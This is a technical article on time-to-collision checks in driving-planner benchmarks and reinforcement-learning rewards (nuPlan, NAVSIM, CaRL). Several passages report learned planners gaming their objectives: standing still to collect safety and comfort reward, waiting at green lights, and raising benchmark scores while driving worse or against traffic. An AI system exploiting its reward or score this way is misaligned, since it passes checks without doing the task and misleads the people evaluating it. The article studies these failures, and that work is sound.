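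nuPlan computes TTC only for some of the actors around the ego vehicle. According to its documentation, actors in front and cross traffic always count. Actors alongside count only when the ego vehicle is not fully inside one lane, as during a lane change, or when it is in an intersection where lanes may merge or divide. Actors behind never count.

nuPlan has a similar rule for collisions, and its documentation gives the reason, which is to count only those that a properly working planner should have prevented. It calls these "at-fault" for simplicity. They include hitting something that has stopped, hitting a moving actor with the front bumper, and side collisions while the ego vehicle is not fully inside one lane. They exclude collisions from behind and any collision while the ego vehicle is standing still. nuPlan gives no separate reason for the TTC exclusions, but they are almost the same.

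Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because recorded traffic does not react, so a car behind may run into an ego vehicle that brakes earlier than the human did. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that they penalise only at-fault collisions because the recorded actors cannot react.

The rule for actors alongside uses lane position as a rough guide to blame. If the ego vehicle is inside its own lane and touches a car in the next lane, the other car probably drifted over, but if the ego vehicle is straddling the line, it probably caused the conflict.

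nuPlan's TTC rule is stricter than its collision rule in one respect. Inside an intersection, a planner can lose its TTC marks for a forecast side collision even if the ego vehicle is keeping to its marked path. nuPlan does not count an actual side collision in the same position as at-fault.

nuPlan also removes any actor from later measurements once the ego vehicle has collided with it, so the two boxes do not keep producing failures while they overlap.

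### NAVSIM's rule

NAVSIM simulates the planner's four-second trajectory with a controller and a kinematic bicycle model, which gives the ego vehicle's position and speed ten times a second. From each of these moments, it projects the ego vehicle forward at constant velocity and heading and tests for overlap every 0.3 seconds. The trajectory passes if the time-to-collision stays above 0.9 seconds throughout.

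A planner therefore fails the check if there is an overlap at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 seconds. *FlowR2A* (2026), which describes NAVSIM's scoring rules in an appendix, gives the length of the projection as 1.0 second. This is consistent with a last test at 0.9 seconds, because the next would come at 1.2. On a straight approach to a stopped car, NAVSIM's limit is the same as nuPlan's, although the stated thresholds differ.

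The longer step leaves wider gaps between tests within one projection. NAVSIM partly makes up for this by starting a new projection every 0.1 seconds, as CaRL's simulator does. It keeps starting projections until the end of the trajectory, so the last one extends to 4.9 seconds after the trajectory starts.

Dauner and colleagues mention that NAVSIM discards some overlaps, such as those with actors behind the ego vehicle. Autoware, an open-source software project for automated cars, adapted NAVSIM's score to its own system and gives fuller rules in *EPDMS Metrics*. Its version measures the angle between the ego vehicle's heading and a line from the ego vehicle to the actor. Actors below 30 degrees are ahead and always count, while those above 150 degrees are behind and never count. Other actors count only if the ego vehicle is in an intersection, across more than one lane or partly outside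 the drivable area.

Under these rules, some cross traffic does not count. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving in a lane away from any intersection, and a car comes out of a driveway on the left. In the projection, the front of that car hits the ego vehicle's side when the car's centre is 2 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and 3 metres to the left. The angle is 56 degrees, so the car is not "ahead" and the overlap does not count. nuPlan's documentation includes cross traffic without this condition. But Autoware describes its angle tests as nuPlan-style, so nuPlan's software may use the same cutoff.

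According to both *FlowR2A* and Autoware, the scorer skips moments when the ego vehicle is stationary, so the vehicle cannot fail the check then, even if another car is about to drive into its front.

### Recorded positions instead of forecasts

Dauner and colleagues explain how the ego vehicle moves during the projection but not how the other boxes move. Autoware's documentation does specify this. Write $E_t(\delta)$ for the ego vehicle's box after a straight-line projection of $\delta$ seconds from moment $t$, and $O(t+\delta)$ for an actor's recorded box at the moment $t+\delta$. Leaving aside the exclusions, the trajectory fails if

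$$
E_t(\delta) \cap O(t+\delta) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for some } t \text{ and some } \delta \in \{0,\ 0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.9\},
$$

which means that the two boxes share at least one point. nuPlan would use $O_t(\delta)$ in place of $O(t+\delta)$, the position forecast from the actor's speed and heading at moment $t$.

The evidence strongly suggests that NAVSIM's original scorer used the actors' recorded positions. Autoware's documentation does not prove this on its own, because Autoware changed parts of the score to suit its own maps and data. But NAVSIM's own documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, also supports it. It explains that in the first version of NAVSIM, the actors followed their recorded future trajectories and the scorer computed all metrics from that simulation. *S2Planner* (2026) calls this a "fixed-future evaluation".

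The scoring function came from PDM-Closed, a planner that, according to the *NAVSIM* paper, uses it to compare candidate trajectories during a nuPlan simulation. A planner has to forecast where other actors will go because it is choosing a trajectory mid-drive, but a benchmark that runs on finished recordings can use their actual positions.

NAVSIM's scorer also has the ego vehicle's simulated path, but the TTC check replaces it with a straight line. Using the simulated path would only repeat the collision test. The TTC check tests whether the ego vehicle would collide if it stopped steering and braking for 0.9 seconds while all other road users moved as they did in the recording.

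This can make NAVSIM stricter than nuPlan. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 2 metres behind another car, both at 10 metres per second, and both start to brake at 6 metres per second squared at the same instant. Their speeds stay equal, so the closing speed in nuPlan's check is always zero and the ego vehicle passes. NAVSIM projects the ego vehicle forward 9 metres in 0.9 seconds without braking, while the recorded car, which is braking, covers only about 6.6 metres. The projected ego vehicle gains about 2.4 metres, which is more than the gap, so it fails. If the car ahead had not braked, the ego vehicle would have passed both checks with the same two-metre gap.

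Recorded positions can also remove false alarms. When a pedestrian walks towards the road and stops at the kerb, a constant-velocity forecast moves them into the ego vehicle's path, while NAVSIM keeps them at the kerb, as recorded. However, a planner that drives fast past the pedestrian then passes the check because the pedestrian happened to stop, which neither the planner nor a human driver could have been sure of.

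The recorded futures also come from a human's drive, so a car that slowed to let the human merge will slow in the same place even if the planner never tries to merge.

The recordings contain the actors' boxes only twice a second, so NAVSIM interpolates between them to get ten positions a second. If it spaces these evenly along a straight line, the interpolated position of a car braking at 6 metres per second squared is at most about 0.2 metres from its true position. Dauner and colleagues found the interpolation accurate enough for scoring.

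NAVSIM's second version uses recorded traffic for only part of its test. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Supplementary Material for: Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a set of 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes continue the real ones as if the ego vehicle had driven differently and was, for example, further to one side or moving at another speed. In these scenes the surrounding traffic responds to the ego vehicle, as *FPD-Drive* (2026) also notes. The actors' later positions come from a traffic simulation, so the TTC result depends partly on how well that simulation imitates real drivers.

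### The human filter

The second version also changed what happens when the human driver fails a test. It uses an extended PDM score with a human filter, which drops a penalty if the recorded human broke the same rule. For each measure $m$, the score that counts is

$$
\mathrm{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0,\\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

NAVSIM's documentation gives the example of a driver who must briefly enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. A planner that does the same should not lose points. The filter also deals with errors in the data. Cao and colleagues found a scene in which a truck hid a green traffic light and the dataset labelled it red, so the human driver appeared to have broken the law.

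The filter applies to TTC, which both NAVSIM's documentation and Cao and colleagues include in the formula. Cao and colleagues give the example of a car making a narrow turn past a parked car. Human drivers often do this safely, but TTC drops below the threshold as the ego vehicle passes. The straight-line projection makes such failures likely, because partway round a tight bend the car may be pointing at a vehicle parked on the outside. Because the human driver also failed the TTC check in the same scene, the planner loses no points for failing it.

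The formula compares whole scenes rather than individual encounters. Suppose the human passed close to a parked van in the first second and failed the check. The planner gives the van plenty of room, but two seconds later it comes within half a second of hitting a cyclist. It still gets the full TTC score because the human scored zero for the scene. If the planner then hit the cyclist, the separate collision measure would apply.

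How often the filter changes a TTC result depends on the choice of scenes. Before any scenes were removed, human drivers passed the check in 97.9 per cent of those in Dauner and colleagues' training data, so the filter would have applied to about 2 per cent. It should almost never apply in the standard training and test sets of NAVSIM's first version, because these exclude every scene in which the human's combined score was below 0.8, and a driver who fails TTC can score at most 7/12, or about 0.58. The second version's 450 real scenes are a different, partly hand-picked set. The filter cannot apply to the synthetic scenes, because no human drove them.

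The filter can go wrong if a software fault makes the human appear to fail. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in one installation of NAVSIM 2.2. The scorer estimates the ego vehicle's speed from the positions in its trajectory, and this calculation became unstable with certain versions of the mathematical libraries. In one case it produced a starting speed of −491 metres per second, when the correct value was about 12.5. Simulated cars ended up kilometres off the road, including those that followed the human driver's path, so the filter cancelled the penalties for leaving the road.

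Wei and colleagues tested this installation with a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other actors. It scored 79.6 out of 100, while the human drivers' own trajectories scored 74.0. When they replaced the unstable calculation, the planner's score fell to 13.3 and the human drivers' score rose to 88.9. They kept the filter switched on, so the instability was the direct cause. They could not tell how many published scores it had affected, because researchers rarely report which versions of these libraries they used.

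In this case, the filter turned failures into passes in only 2.63 per cent of the blind planner's TTC results, compared with more than 99.9 per cent of its results for staying on the road. A car fails TTC only if it comes close to another actor, and a car that the fault has sent kilometres away usually has none nearby. The blind planner failed TTC in only 5.0 per cent of scenes, while PDM-Closed, which takes account of other actors, failed in 18.0 per cent. Even the TTC results that the filter left unchanged favoured the wrong planner under the fault.

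### The three rules compared

| | CaRL | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's motion | constant speed, bicycle model | constant speed and heading | constant speed and heading |
| Other actors' motion | constant speed, bicycle model | constant speed and heading | recorded; simulated in version 2's follow-up scenes |
| Horizon | 1.0 s | 3.0 s, but only the first 0.9 s can cause a failure | 0.9 s |
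| Step | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Threshold | fails on overlap by 1.0 s | TTC must exceed 0.95 s | TTC must exceed 0.9 s |
| Actors counted | all | ahead and crossing; alongside if the ego vehicle is between lanes or in an intersection | ahead; others except those behind if the ego vehicle is between lanes, in an intersection or off the drivable area |

Suppose a traffic light has just turned green. The ego vehicle is approaching at 8 metres per second, and the last car in the queue is still stationary 7 metres ahead. At that instant the car ahead starts to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle starts to brake at the same rate. After 1.3 seconds both are travelling at 4 metres per second, 1.7 metres apart. The ego vehicle then stops braking, and the two do not collide.

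CaRL's check fails the ego vehicle at the first moment, because it forecasts that the vehicle will travel 8 metres while the car ahead stays still. nuPlan's check also fails it, because the forecast travel reaches 7.2 metres after 0.9 seconds. NAVSIM's check uses the recorded position of the car ahead, which has moved 1.2 metres by then, leaving a gap of 1 metre. The later projections also stay clear, the closest by about 45 centimetres, so the trajectory passes.

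If the driver ahead had missed the green light, the same trajectory would have failed all three checks. It would also have ended in a collision, because a car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 10.7 metres to stop from that speed.

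## Turning a failed check into a penalty

A failed check affects a planner only through the penalty attached to it. In nuPlan and NAVSIM, the penalty lowers the final score. CaRL applies it during training, which uses reinforcement learning. The planner tries commands in simulation and receives a number, called the reward, after every step. The training algorithm then makes the commands that led to more reward more likely. What CaRL learns from a failed check depends on the size of the penalty, how long it lasts and how it combines with the rest of the reward.

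### CaRL's reward

Jaeger and colleagues reward CaRL for one thing, progress along the route. The reward at step $t$ is

$$
r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T_t.
$$

$\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route covered during that step, so a perfect drive earns 100 points in total. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means no penalty. A failed TTC check sets its factor to 0.5. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets another factor to 0, and speeding lowers a third gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit. The comfort factor depends on six limits, on quantities such as acceleration and turning rate, and drops by a twelfth for each limit the car exceeds.

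Collisions and other serious faults, such as running a red light or leaving the road, end the episode (one simulated drive), so the car earns no more progress. $T_t$ deducts 1 extra point for a collision or for running a red light. Jaeger and colleagues keep this deduction small because a planner crashes often early in training, and a large deduction would discourage it from driving at all.

The TTC factor stays at 0.5 for the next 500 simulator steps in CARLA, which is 50 seconds at ten steps per second, and until the episode ends in nuPlan. A penalty on a single step would be too weak. At 5 metres per second, a little above CaRL's average speed in CARLA, the car covers 0.05 per cent of a one-kilometre training route in each step, so halving one step's progress would take away only 0.025 points. If the car had just braked to a standstill, the penalty would have no effect, because there would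 be no progress to halve.

If the car fails the check halfway along that route, it receives 12.5 of the 25 points for the 250 metres it covers over the next 50 seconds. If it hit something at that point instead, it would lose the remaining 50 points and 1 more. With only 100 metres to go, it would lose 5 points for failing the check and 11 for a collision.

The training algorithm also discounts later rewards, multiplying those that arrive $k$ steps from now by $0.99^k$. Progress 10 seconds ahead therefore counts for 37 per cent of its value, and progress 50 seconds ahead for less than 1 per cent. After discounting, the failed check at the halfway point takes away about 2.5 points and the collision about 6. Extending the penalty beyond 50 seconds would make almost no difference.

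If a crash follows a second after the failed check, the TTC penalty hardly matters, because it takes away just a quarter of a point before the episode ends. The penalty mainly affects close calls that end without contact.

### What CaRL knows about the check

CaRL takes a top-down image of the scene as input, in which the brightness of each vehicle's box indicates its speed. Jaeger and colleagues also draw a line in front of each vehicle showing its constant-velocity forecast. CaRL therefore receives a forecast much like the one that determines its penalty, although the two can differ for a turning car.

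Neither the image nor CaRL's other inputs show whether the car has recently failed a check. If they did, a planner could learn to follow other cars more closely after its first failure. In nuPlan, one failure sets the factor to 0.5 for the rest of the drive, so a second failure should add no further penalty.

Training uses a second network, called the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares this estimate with the actual reward to determine whether a command was better or worse than usual. After a failed check, the reward is halved for 50 seconds, but the cause isn't visible in the scene. Without this information, the value function would overestimate the reward, and good commands during that time would look bad. Jaeger and colleagues therefore give it an input showing how long the TTC penalty will last. Adding this input together with several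 similar ones, such as the remaining length of the route, barely changed the driving score in CARLA, which went from 42 to 41.

### The survival bonus in nuPlan

A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car reaches the end of its route earlier. With a reward for progress alone, Jaeger and colleagues found that the planner drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a constant bonus for every step the car survives:

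$$
r_t^{*} = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}, \qquad s = 0.6,\quad N = 150.
$$

Of the 100 points for a perfect drive, 40 now come from progress and 60 from the survival bonus. The TTC factor multiplies only the progress points. A car that makes steady progress and fails the check after 7.5 seconds loses 10 points, while a collision at the same moment loses it about 50. Without the bonus, the losses would be 25 and 51 points, so the bonus reduces the penalty for a failed check from about half that of a collision to about a fifth. Failing the check after completing the route doesn't lower the score.

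### Adding the measures instead

nuPlan's own score multiplies only for the most serious faults. For the other measures it takes a weighted average:

$$
\mathrm{CLS} = 100 \times M \times \frac{5\,P + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 4\,S + 2\,C}{16}.
$$

$P$ is progress, $S$ is compliance with the speed limit and $C$ is comfort, each between 0 and 1. $M$, the product of the multipliers, is 0 if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or gets stuck. If $M$ is 1, a failed TTC check therefore lowers the score by 5/16 of the maximum, or about 31 points. A car with a progress score of 0.9 and no other faults gets 96.9 points if it passes the check and 65.6 if it fails.

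NAVSIM's first version has fewer measures in the average, so TTC has more weight. Dauner and colleagues give progress and TTC a weight of 5 each and comfort a weight of 2. A failed check therefore lowers the score by 5/12, or about 42 points out of 100. A trajectory with full marks for comfort and a progress score of 0.88 (the human average in the filtered training scenes) gets 95.0 if it passes and 53.3 if it fails. The second version adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average, which brings the penalty back to 5/16, according to the formula in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026).

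A failed check lowers this average by the same amount no matter how far the car has driven. CaRL's reward instead halves the points for any progress the car makes after a failed check, so a slow car loses fewer points than a fast one.

Jaeger and colleagues tried both designs in nuPlan. For the additive version, they took the penalties for TTC, comfort and speeding out of the product and added them to progress, using nuPlan's own proportions. They also doubled the amount of training.

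| | Multiplicative, 500 million samples | Additive, 1 billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score, non-reactive traffic | 91.3 | 93.9 |
| Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | 90.6 | 93.1 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions, non-reactive | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| TTC, non-reactive | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Progress, non-reactive | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Speed limit, non-reactive | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Comfort, non-reactive | 89.1 | 97.1 |

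The additive version was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It had both a different reward and extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. With the score's weights applied, comfort improved by about 1.0 point, progress by 0.5 and TTC by 0.4. The collision score did not improve.

### When standing still pays

In CARLA, the additive reward made CaRL drive worse. A car that never moves keeps a safe distance from everything ahead, obeys the speed limit and gives a comfortable ride, so it gets the full reward for all three.

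With nuPlan's weights, those three measures make up 11/16 of the total. Suppose the 100 points are spread evenly over a 15-second drive. A car that stands still gets 69 points, while a policy early in training that drives perfectly for three seconds and then crashes gets 20. The algorithm therefore learns to stand still long before it has learned to drive well enough to score more. In CaRL's multiplicative reward, standing still scores nothing, so even a short and clumsy drive usually scores higher.

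The additive reward works in nuPlan because the car can't easily avoid driving in that simulator. It starts each simulation at the human driver's speed, and recorded cars may hit it if it stops. nuPlan's score also includes a multiplier that penalizes getting stuck. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive version only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

CaRL reports a similar failure with Roach, an earlier CARLA planner whose reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. With 1,024 samples per training update instead of 256, planners trained on Roach's reward didn't move at all on many routes, and the driving score fell from 34 to 2. The same change raised the score from 21 to 38 with CaRL's reward. During training with Roach's reward, some planners also learned to wait at green lights, because a car stopped at a red light earned the full speed reward and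 the light would soon be red again.

Other rewards that give too little credit for progress have the same weakness. In *DriveMind* (2025), planners trained with CaRL's algorithm slowed almost to a standstill when their only reward was a penalty for collisions. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner on parts of NAVSIM's second score. With the safety measures alone, including TTC, the planner avoided collisions well but made little progress. Adding a reward for progress raised its overall score substantially, to 82.4.

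Rewards can also fail in the opposite direction. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, whose reward deducts a little for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, the deductions add up to more than the penalty for a collision, and the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle. CaRL's reward has no such deduction, although in CARLA an episode ends after 90 seconds without movement.

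### What a yes-or-no penalty teaches

A pass-or-fail check doesn't distinguish a close call from a certain crash. A car approaching a stationary one at 10 metres per second fails CaRL's check at a gap of 9 metres, even though braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in 8.3 metres. At 1 metre a crash is certain, but the TTC penalty is the same. Once the car has failed the check, its only incentive to brake harder is to avoid losing the rest of the episode in a collision.

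A TTC of 1.1 seconds earns as much as one of 10 seconds, because both are above the threshold. CaRL probably still learns to keep some margin, because it picks its commands partly at random during training, so a car that aims for a TTC of 1.05 seconds will sometimes drop below 1 second and lose reward. But the size of that margin depends on how random the commands are, not on how dangerous the situation is.

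*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this problem in nuPlan's comfort test, which is also pass-or-fail. It compares the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning on a modified nuPlan score. In non-reactive traffic, the planner's closed-loop score rose by 3.4 points after training. Its strongest jerks (sudden changes in acceleration) became stronger on average, but its comfort mark didn't measurably change because most drives stayed within the limits.

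*StyleDrive* (2025) criticises NAVSIM's check for ignoring how soon the forecast collision would happen. It proposes a threshold of 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for neutral and 1.2 for conservative. With any of these thresholds, a trajectory still scores either 1 or 0.

### Graded penalties

A graded penalty grows as TTC falls. Abouelazm and colleagues favour this kind, with a separate penalty for actual collisions. In their general form, the penalty is zero above a TTC threshold and some function of TTC below it. A common choice of function is $1/\mathrm{TTC}$, which doubles each time TTC halves and has no upper limit.

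Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, use a bounded function with a threshold of 4 seconds:

$$
f = \left(\frac{\mathrm{TTC}}{4}\right)^2 - 1 \quad \text{for } 0 \le \mathrm{TTC} < 4.
$$

A collision costs 50 and ends the episode. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, study emergency braking in a line of three vehicles and use an S-shaped function:

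$$
f = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\mathrm{TTC}/\tau}},
$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the penalty fades. They chose it because it stays bounded and changes smoothly, which makes training more stable. Vehicles that are moving apart need a separate rule, because their calculated TTC is negative and the formula would give them the largest penalties.

The table compares the penalties, with $\tau$ set to 1 second. Each system multiplies its penalty by its own weight, so only the changes within a column matter.

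| TTC | Pass or fail at 1 s | Inverse | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 s | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 s | 0 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 s | 1 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

A graded penalty can still fail to separate near misses from near-certain crashes. Most of the increase in the function that Kumar and colleagues use comes as time-to-collision falls from 4 to 2 seconds. From 1 second down to 0 it grows by only 0.06, so in the range where CaRL's check fails it is almost as flat as a pass-or-fail penalty. The inverse of time-to-collision grows fastest in that range, but near 0 seconds it becomes so large that it can outweigh the rest of the reward.

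A high threshold also penalises ordinary driving. Suppose a car brakes gently for a queue, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres behind the last vehicle. At speed $v$ the remaining gap is $v^2/4 + 2$ metres, so its TTC is

$$
\frac{v}{4} + \frac{2}{v}.
$$

The time-to-collision reaches a minimum of 1.4 seconds at about 2.8 metres per second, just before the car stops. The whole manoeuvre passes a one-second check. With a four-second threshold, the penalty reaches 0.88 out of 1, although nothing dangerous has happened.

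Kumar and colleagues' TTC penalty encourages the car to leave very large gaps. They balance it with a reward that is highest when the gap equals 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, or 17 metres at 10 metres per second. To help prevent crashes, the program also overrides any command that would bring the car closer than a calculated safe distance, and brakes as hard as it can instead.

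*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a reward that, like CaRL's, multiplies progress by factors for TTC, speed, comfort and other measures. It keeps the TTC factor at 0.1 or above, so the car still gets some reward for moving forward after a mistake, and subtracts a further penalty when TTC is close to critical. If the car collides at any point in a 3.2-second stretch, the reward for the whole stretch is −5.

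### Choosing trajectories by their score

A planner can also use the score while it drives. PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, does this without any learning. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions (the centre line and one metre to either side) to make 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them with a function close to nuPlan's own, and follows the one with the highest score.

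The scoring makes a large difference. PDM-Closed extends a simpler nuPlan planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance with the Intelligent Driver Model. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in non-reactive traffic, compared with 75.6 for the simpler planner, and its TTC mark was 93.3, compared with 78.9. PLUTO, a learned planner, gained 3.9 points in non-reactive traffic and 11.7 in reactive traffic when PDM-Closed's scoring module chose among its trajectories. Such gains may come partly from safer driving and partly from choosing trajectories by nearly the same measure that decides the final score.

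NAVSIM took its PDM score from this planner, and the score's weights show how the planner chooses between candidates. The TTC check and progress each have a weight of 5 in the average, and failing the check lowers the score by as much as progress can raise it. So if two collision-free candidates are equally comfortable and only one passes the check, that one never scores lower.

Comfort can reverse the order, so that a candidate that fails the TTC check outscores one that passes. Suppose one candidate carries on and makes full progress. It fails the TTC check but doesn't collide within the four seconds, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. Another brakes hard enough to pass the check, but the braking breaks a comfort limit and cuts the progress score to 0.3. It scores (1.5 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.54, so the planner chooses the first candidate.

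The choice also depends on the planner's forecast of other road users. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested a planner that combines reinforcement learning with this kind of scoring. In highly interactive scenes, looking ahead beyond a certain point made the planner perform worse. The paper attributes this to the forecast ignoring how others would respond to the ego vehicle, which makes the planner too cautious.

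### Training on the PDM score

In 2025 and 2026, many developers began to train planners directly on the PDM score. They usually start with imitation learning, where the network copies recorded human driving. The network then proposes trajectories, the scoring program simulates them, and the score becomes the reward. *ReCogDrive* (2025) describes one such planner. The practice is common enough that *DriveFine* (2026) marks the planners trained this way in its results table.

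*RAPiD* (2026) uses the score less directly. It trains a second network to predict a version of the score that includes TTC, then uses the predictions to train a faster planner and to choose among that planner's trajectories on the road. According to Zhu and colleagues, Qwen-Drive changes the weights for progress, TTC and comfort to 6, 4 and 2. A failed TTC check then removes a third of the maximum weighted average instead of five-twelfths, and a trajectory can offset that loss by gaining two-thirds of the maximum progress score.

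A reward based on the PDM score also depends on how PDM-Closed drives. *FlowR2A* explains that NAVSIM measures progress relative to the trajectory PDM-Closed would have driven. The progress score can't exceed 1, so a planner earns no extra reward for getting further than PDM-Closed safely would.

Zhu and colleagues compared four planners before and after training on this kind of reward. They also tested the planners in a closed-loop simulator, where each one replanned every half second for four seconds. In one version, a controller and a bicycle model turned the plan into motion, as in NAVSIM. In the other, the car followed the plan exactly.

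| Planner | NAVSIM score before and after | Closed-loop change, with controller | Closed-loop change, exact motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 → 90.5 | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 → 90.3 | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | +18.6 | +15.6 |

All four improved under NAVSIM's scoring conditions, but three got much worse when the car followed their plans exactly. With exact motion, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 of 288 scenes before the training and 111 after it. Its plans usually had the car slowing down, but each new plan set a higher speed than the one before. The decline may be because NAVSIM's controller smooths out faults in the plans, so the training never penalised them, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

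Zhu and colleagues also found that planners can gain points by neglecting what the score leaves out. NAVSIM's first version does not score whether a planner drives on the correct side of the road. The researchers constructed 42 pairs of trajectories in which only one of each pair drove against the traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. Both trajectories in each pair passed the collision test and got the same TTC mark, and the average scores of the two groups were almost identical. After training on the score, both ReCogDrive planners drove in the wrong direction more often, while NoRD did so less often.

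None of these cases depends on the TTC term. The closest documented example of a planner exploiting it is the car that stands still in CARLA, which is also rewarded for speed and comfort. A planner could in principle learn to keep its TTC just above the threshold, since a larger margin earns no extra reward. If it did, nuPlan's histogram of the smallest TTC in each drive would show a cluster just above 0.95 seconds that was absent before the planner trained on the score.

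## Dangers the check misses and safe situations it flags

A missed danger is a hazardous situation that passes the TTC check, and a false alarm is an acceptable situation that fails it. Most of these errors occur because the forecast keeps every road user at its present speed. The *Time To Collision (TTC)* catalogue entry rates the measure's sensitivity as medium, because a critical scene may contain no forecast collision, and its specificity as high, because few harmless scenes contain one.

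The examples below use CaRL's one-second threshold. Unless stated otherwise, vehicles brake at 6 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road.

### Following too closely

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead both drive at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 5 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the ego vehicle passes the check. The car ahead then makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. After $t$ seconds the closing speed is $8t$ and the gap is $5 - 4t^2$, so TTC falls to one second when

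$$
5 - 4t^2 = 8t, \qquad \text{which gives } t = 0.5.
$$

The gap is now 4 metres and the closing speed is 4 metres per second. If the ego vehicle now brakes equally hard, the closing speed stays the same and the cars collide one second later.

Two cars that brake equally hard from the same speed need the same distance to stop, so the ego vehicle avoids a crash only if the gap is at least as long as the distance it covers before it starts to brake. At 15 metres per second it covers 5 metres in a third of a second, but the check fails only after half a second. A car that waited for the check to fail before braking would have to start about 26 metres behind to avoid a crash.

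Time headway measures this danger directly. It is the gap divided by the follower's own speed:

$$
h = \frac{d}{v_F}.
$$

In the example, the headway is 5 / 15, or 0.33 seconds. Vogel argued in 2003 for measuring both headway and TTC. According to the summary in *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras*, a short headway indicates a potentially dangerous situation even when TTC is undefined, while a small TTC indicates an actual approaching conflict. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022) draw the same distinction in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving* and add that a small TTC can occur only with a small headway. This follows from the formulas, because the closing speed can't exceed the follower's speed unless the car ahead is reversing.

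*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems for use on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, already sets minimum headways. For cars, the minimum rises from 1.0 seconds at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 54 km/h it is 1.54 seconds, or about 23 metres, more than four times the gap in the example. The system must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in.

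CaRL's reward and the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores have no headway term. A planner can still learn to keep its distance if cars ahead often brake hard during training, because following closely then leads to failed checks and crashes. But in a test drive where nobody brakes, a planner that follows at 5 metres gets the same TTC score as one that follows at 25.

### When stopping takes longer than the horizon

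The horizon is how far ahead in time the forecast runs. If the ego vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, a check with horizon $T$ first fails at a distance of $vT$. A car that brakes at $b$ metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. The braking distance is longer than the warning distance when

$$
\frac{v^2}{2b} > vT, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v > 2bT.
$$

With braking of 6 metres per second squared and a horizon of one second, the limit is 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h. Above that speed, the ego vehicle is already too close to stop in time when it first fails the check. On a wet road that allows only 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 6 metres per second. If the obstacle is moving steadily in the same direction, the same formula gives the limit on the closing speed.

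The check often misses a danger only for a moment. As the car gets closer, it fails the check, and if it crashes, the collision test records it. The danger goes unrecorded if the obstacle moves away just in time or if the test ends too early. Suppose a NAVSIM trajectory ends with the ego vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres from a stationary queue. The last projection moves the vehicle 18 metres, so the trajectory passes the check, even though the vehicle would need 33 metres to stop.

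One reply is that the threshold need not be fixed. A car that closes at $\Delta v$ and reacts after $\tau$ seconds can just avoid a collision by braking if its TTC is

$$
\mathrm{TTC}_{\text{needed}} = \tau + \frac{\Delta v}{2b}.
$$

Wang and colleagues use this formula to search recorded traffic for dangerous encounters. The United Nations regulation uses it for cut-ins, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared. In the version in force from January 2023, the system must avoid a collision if TTC exceeds the result of the formula when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule assumes that the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

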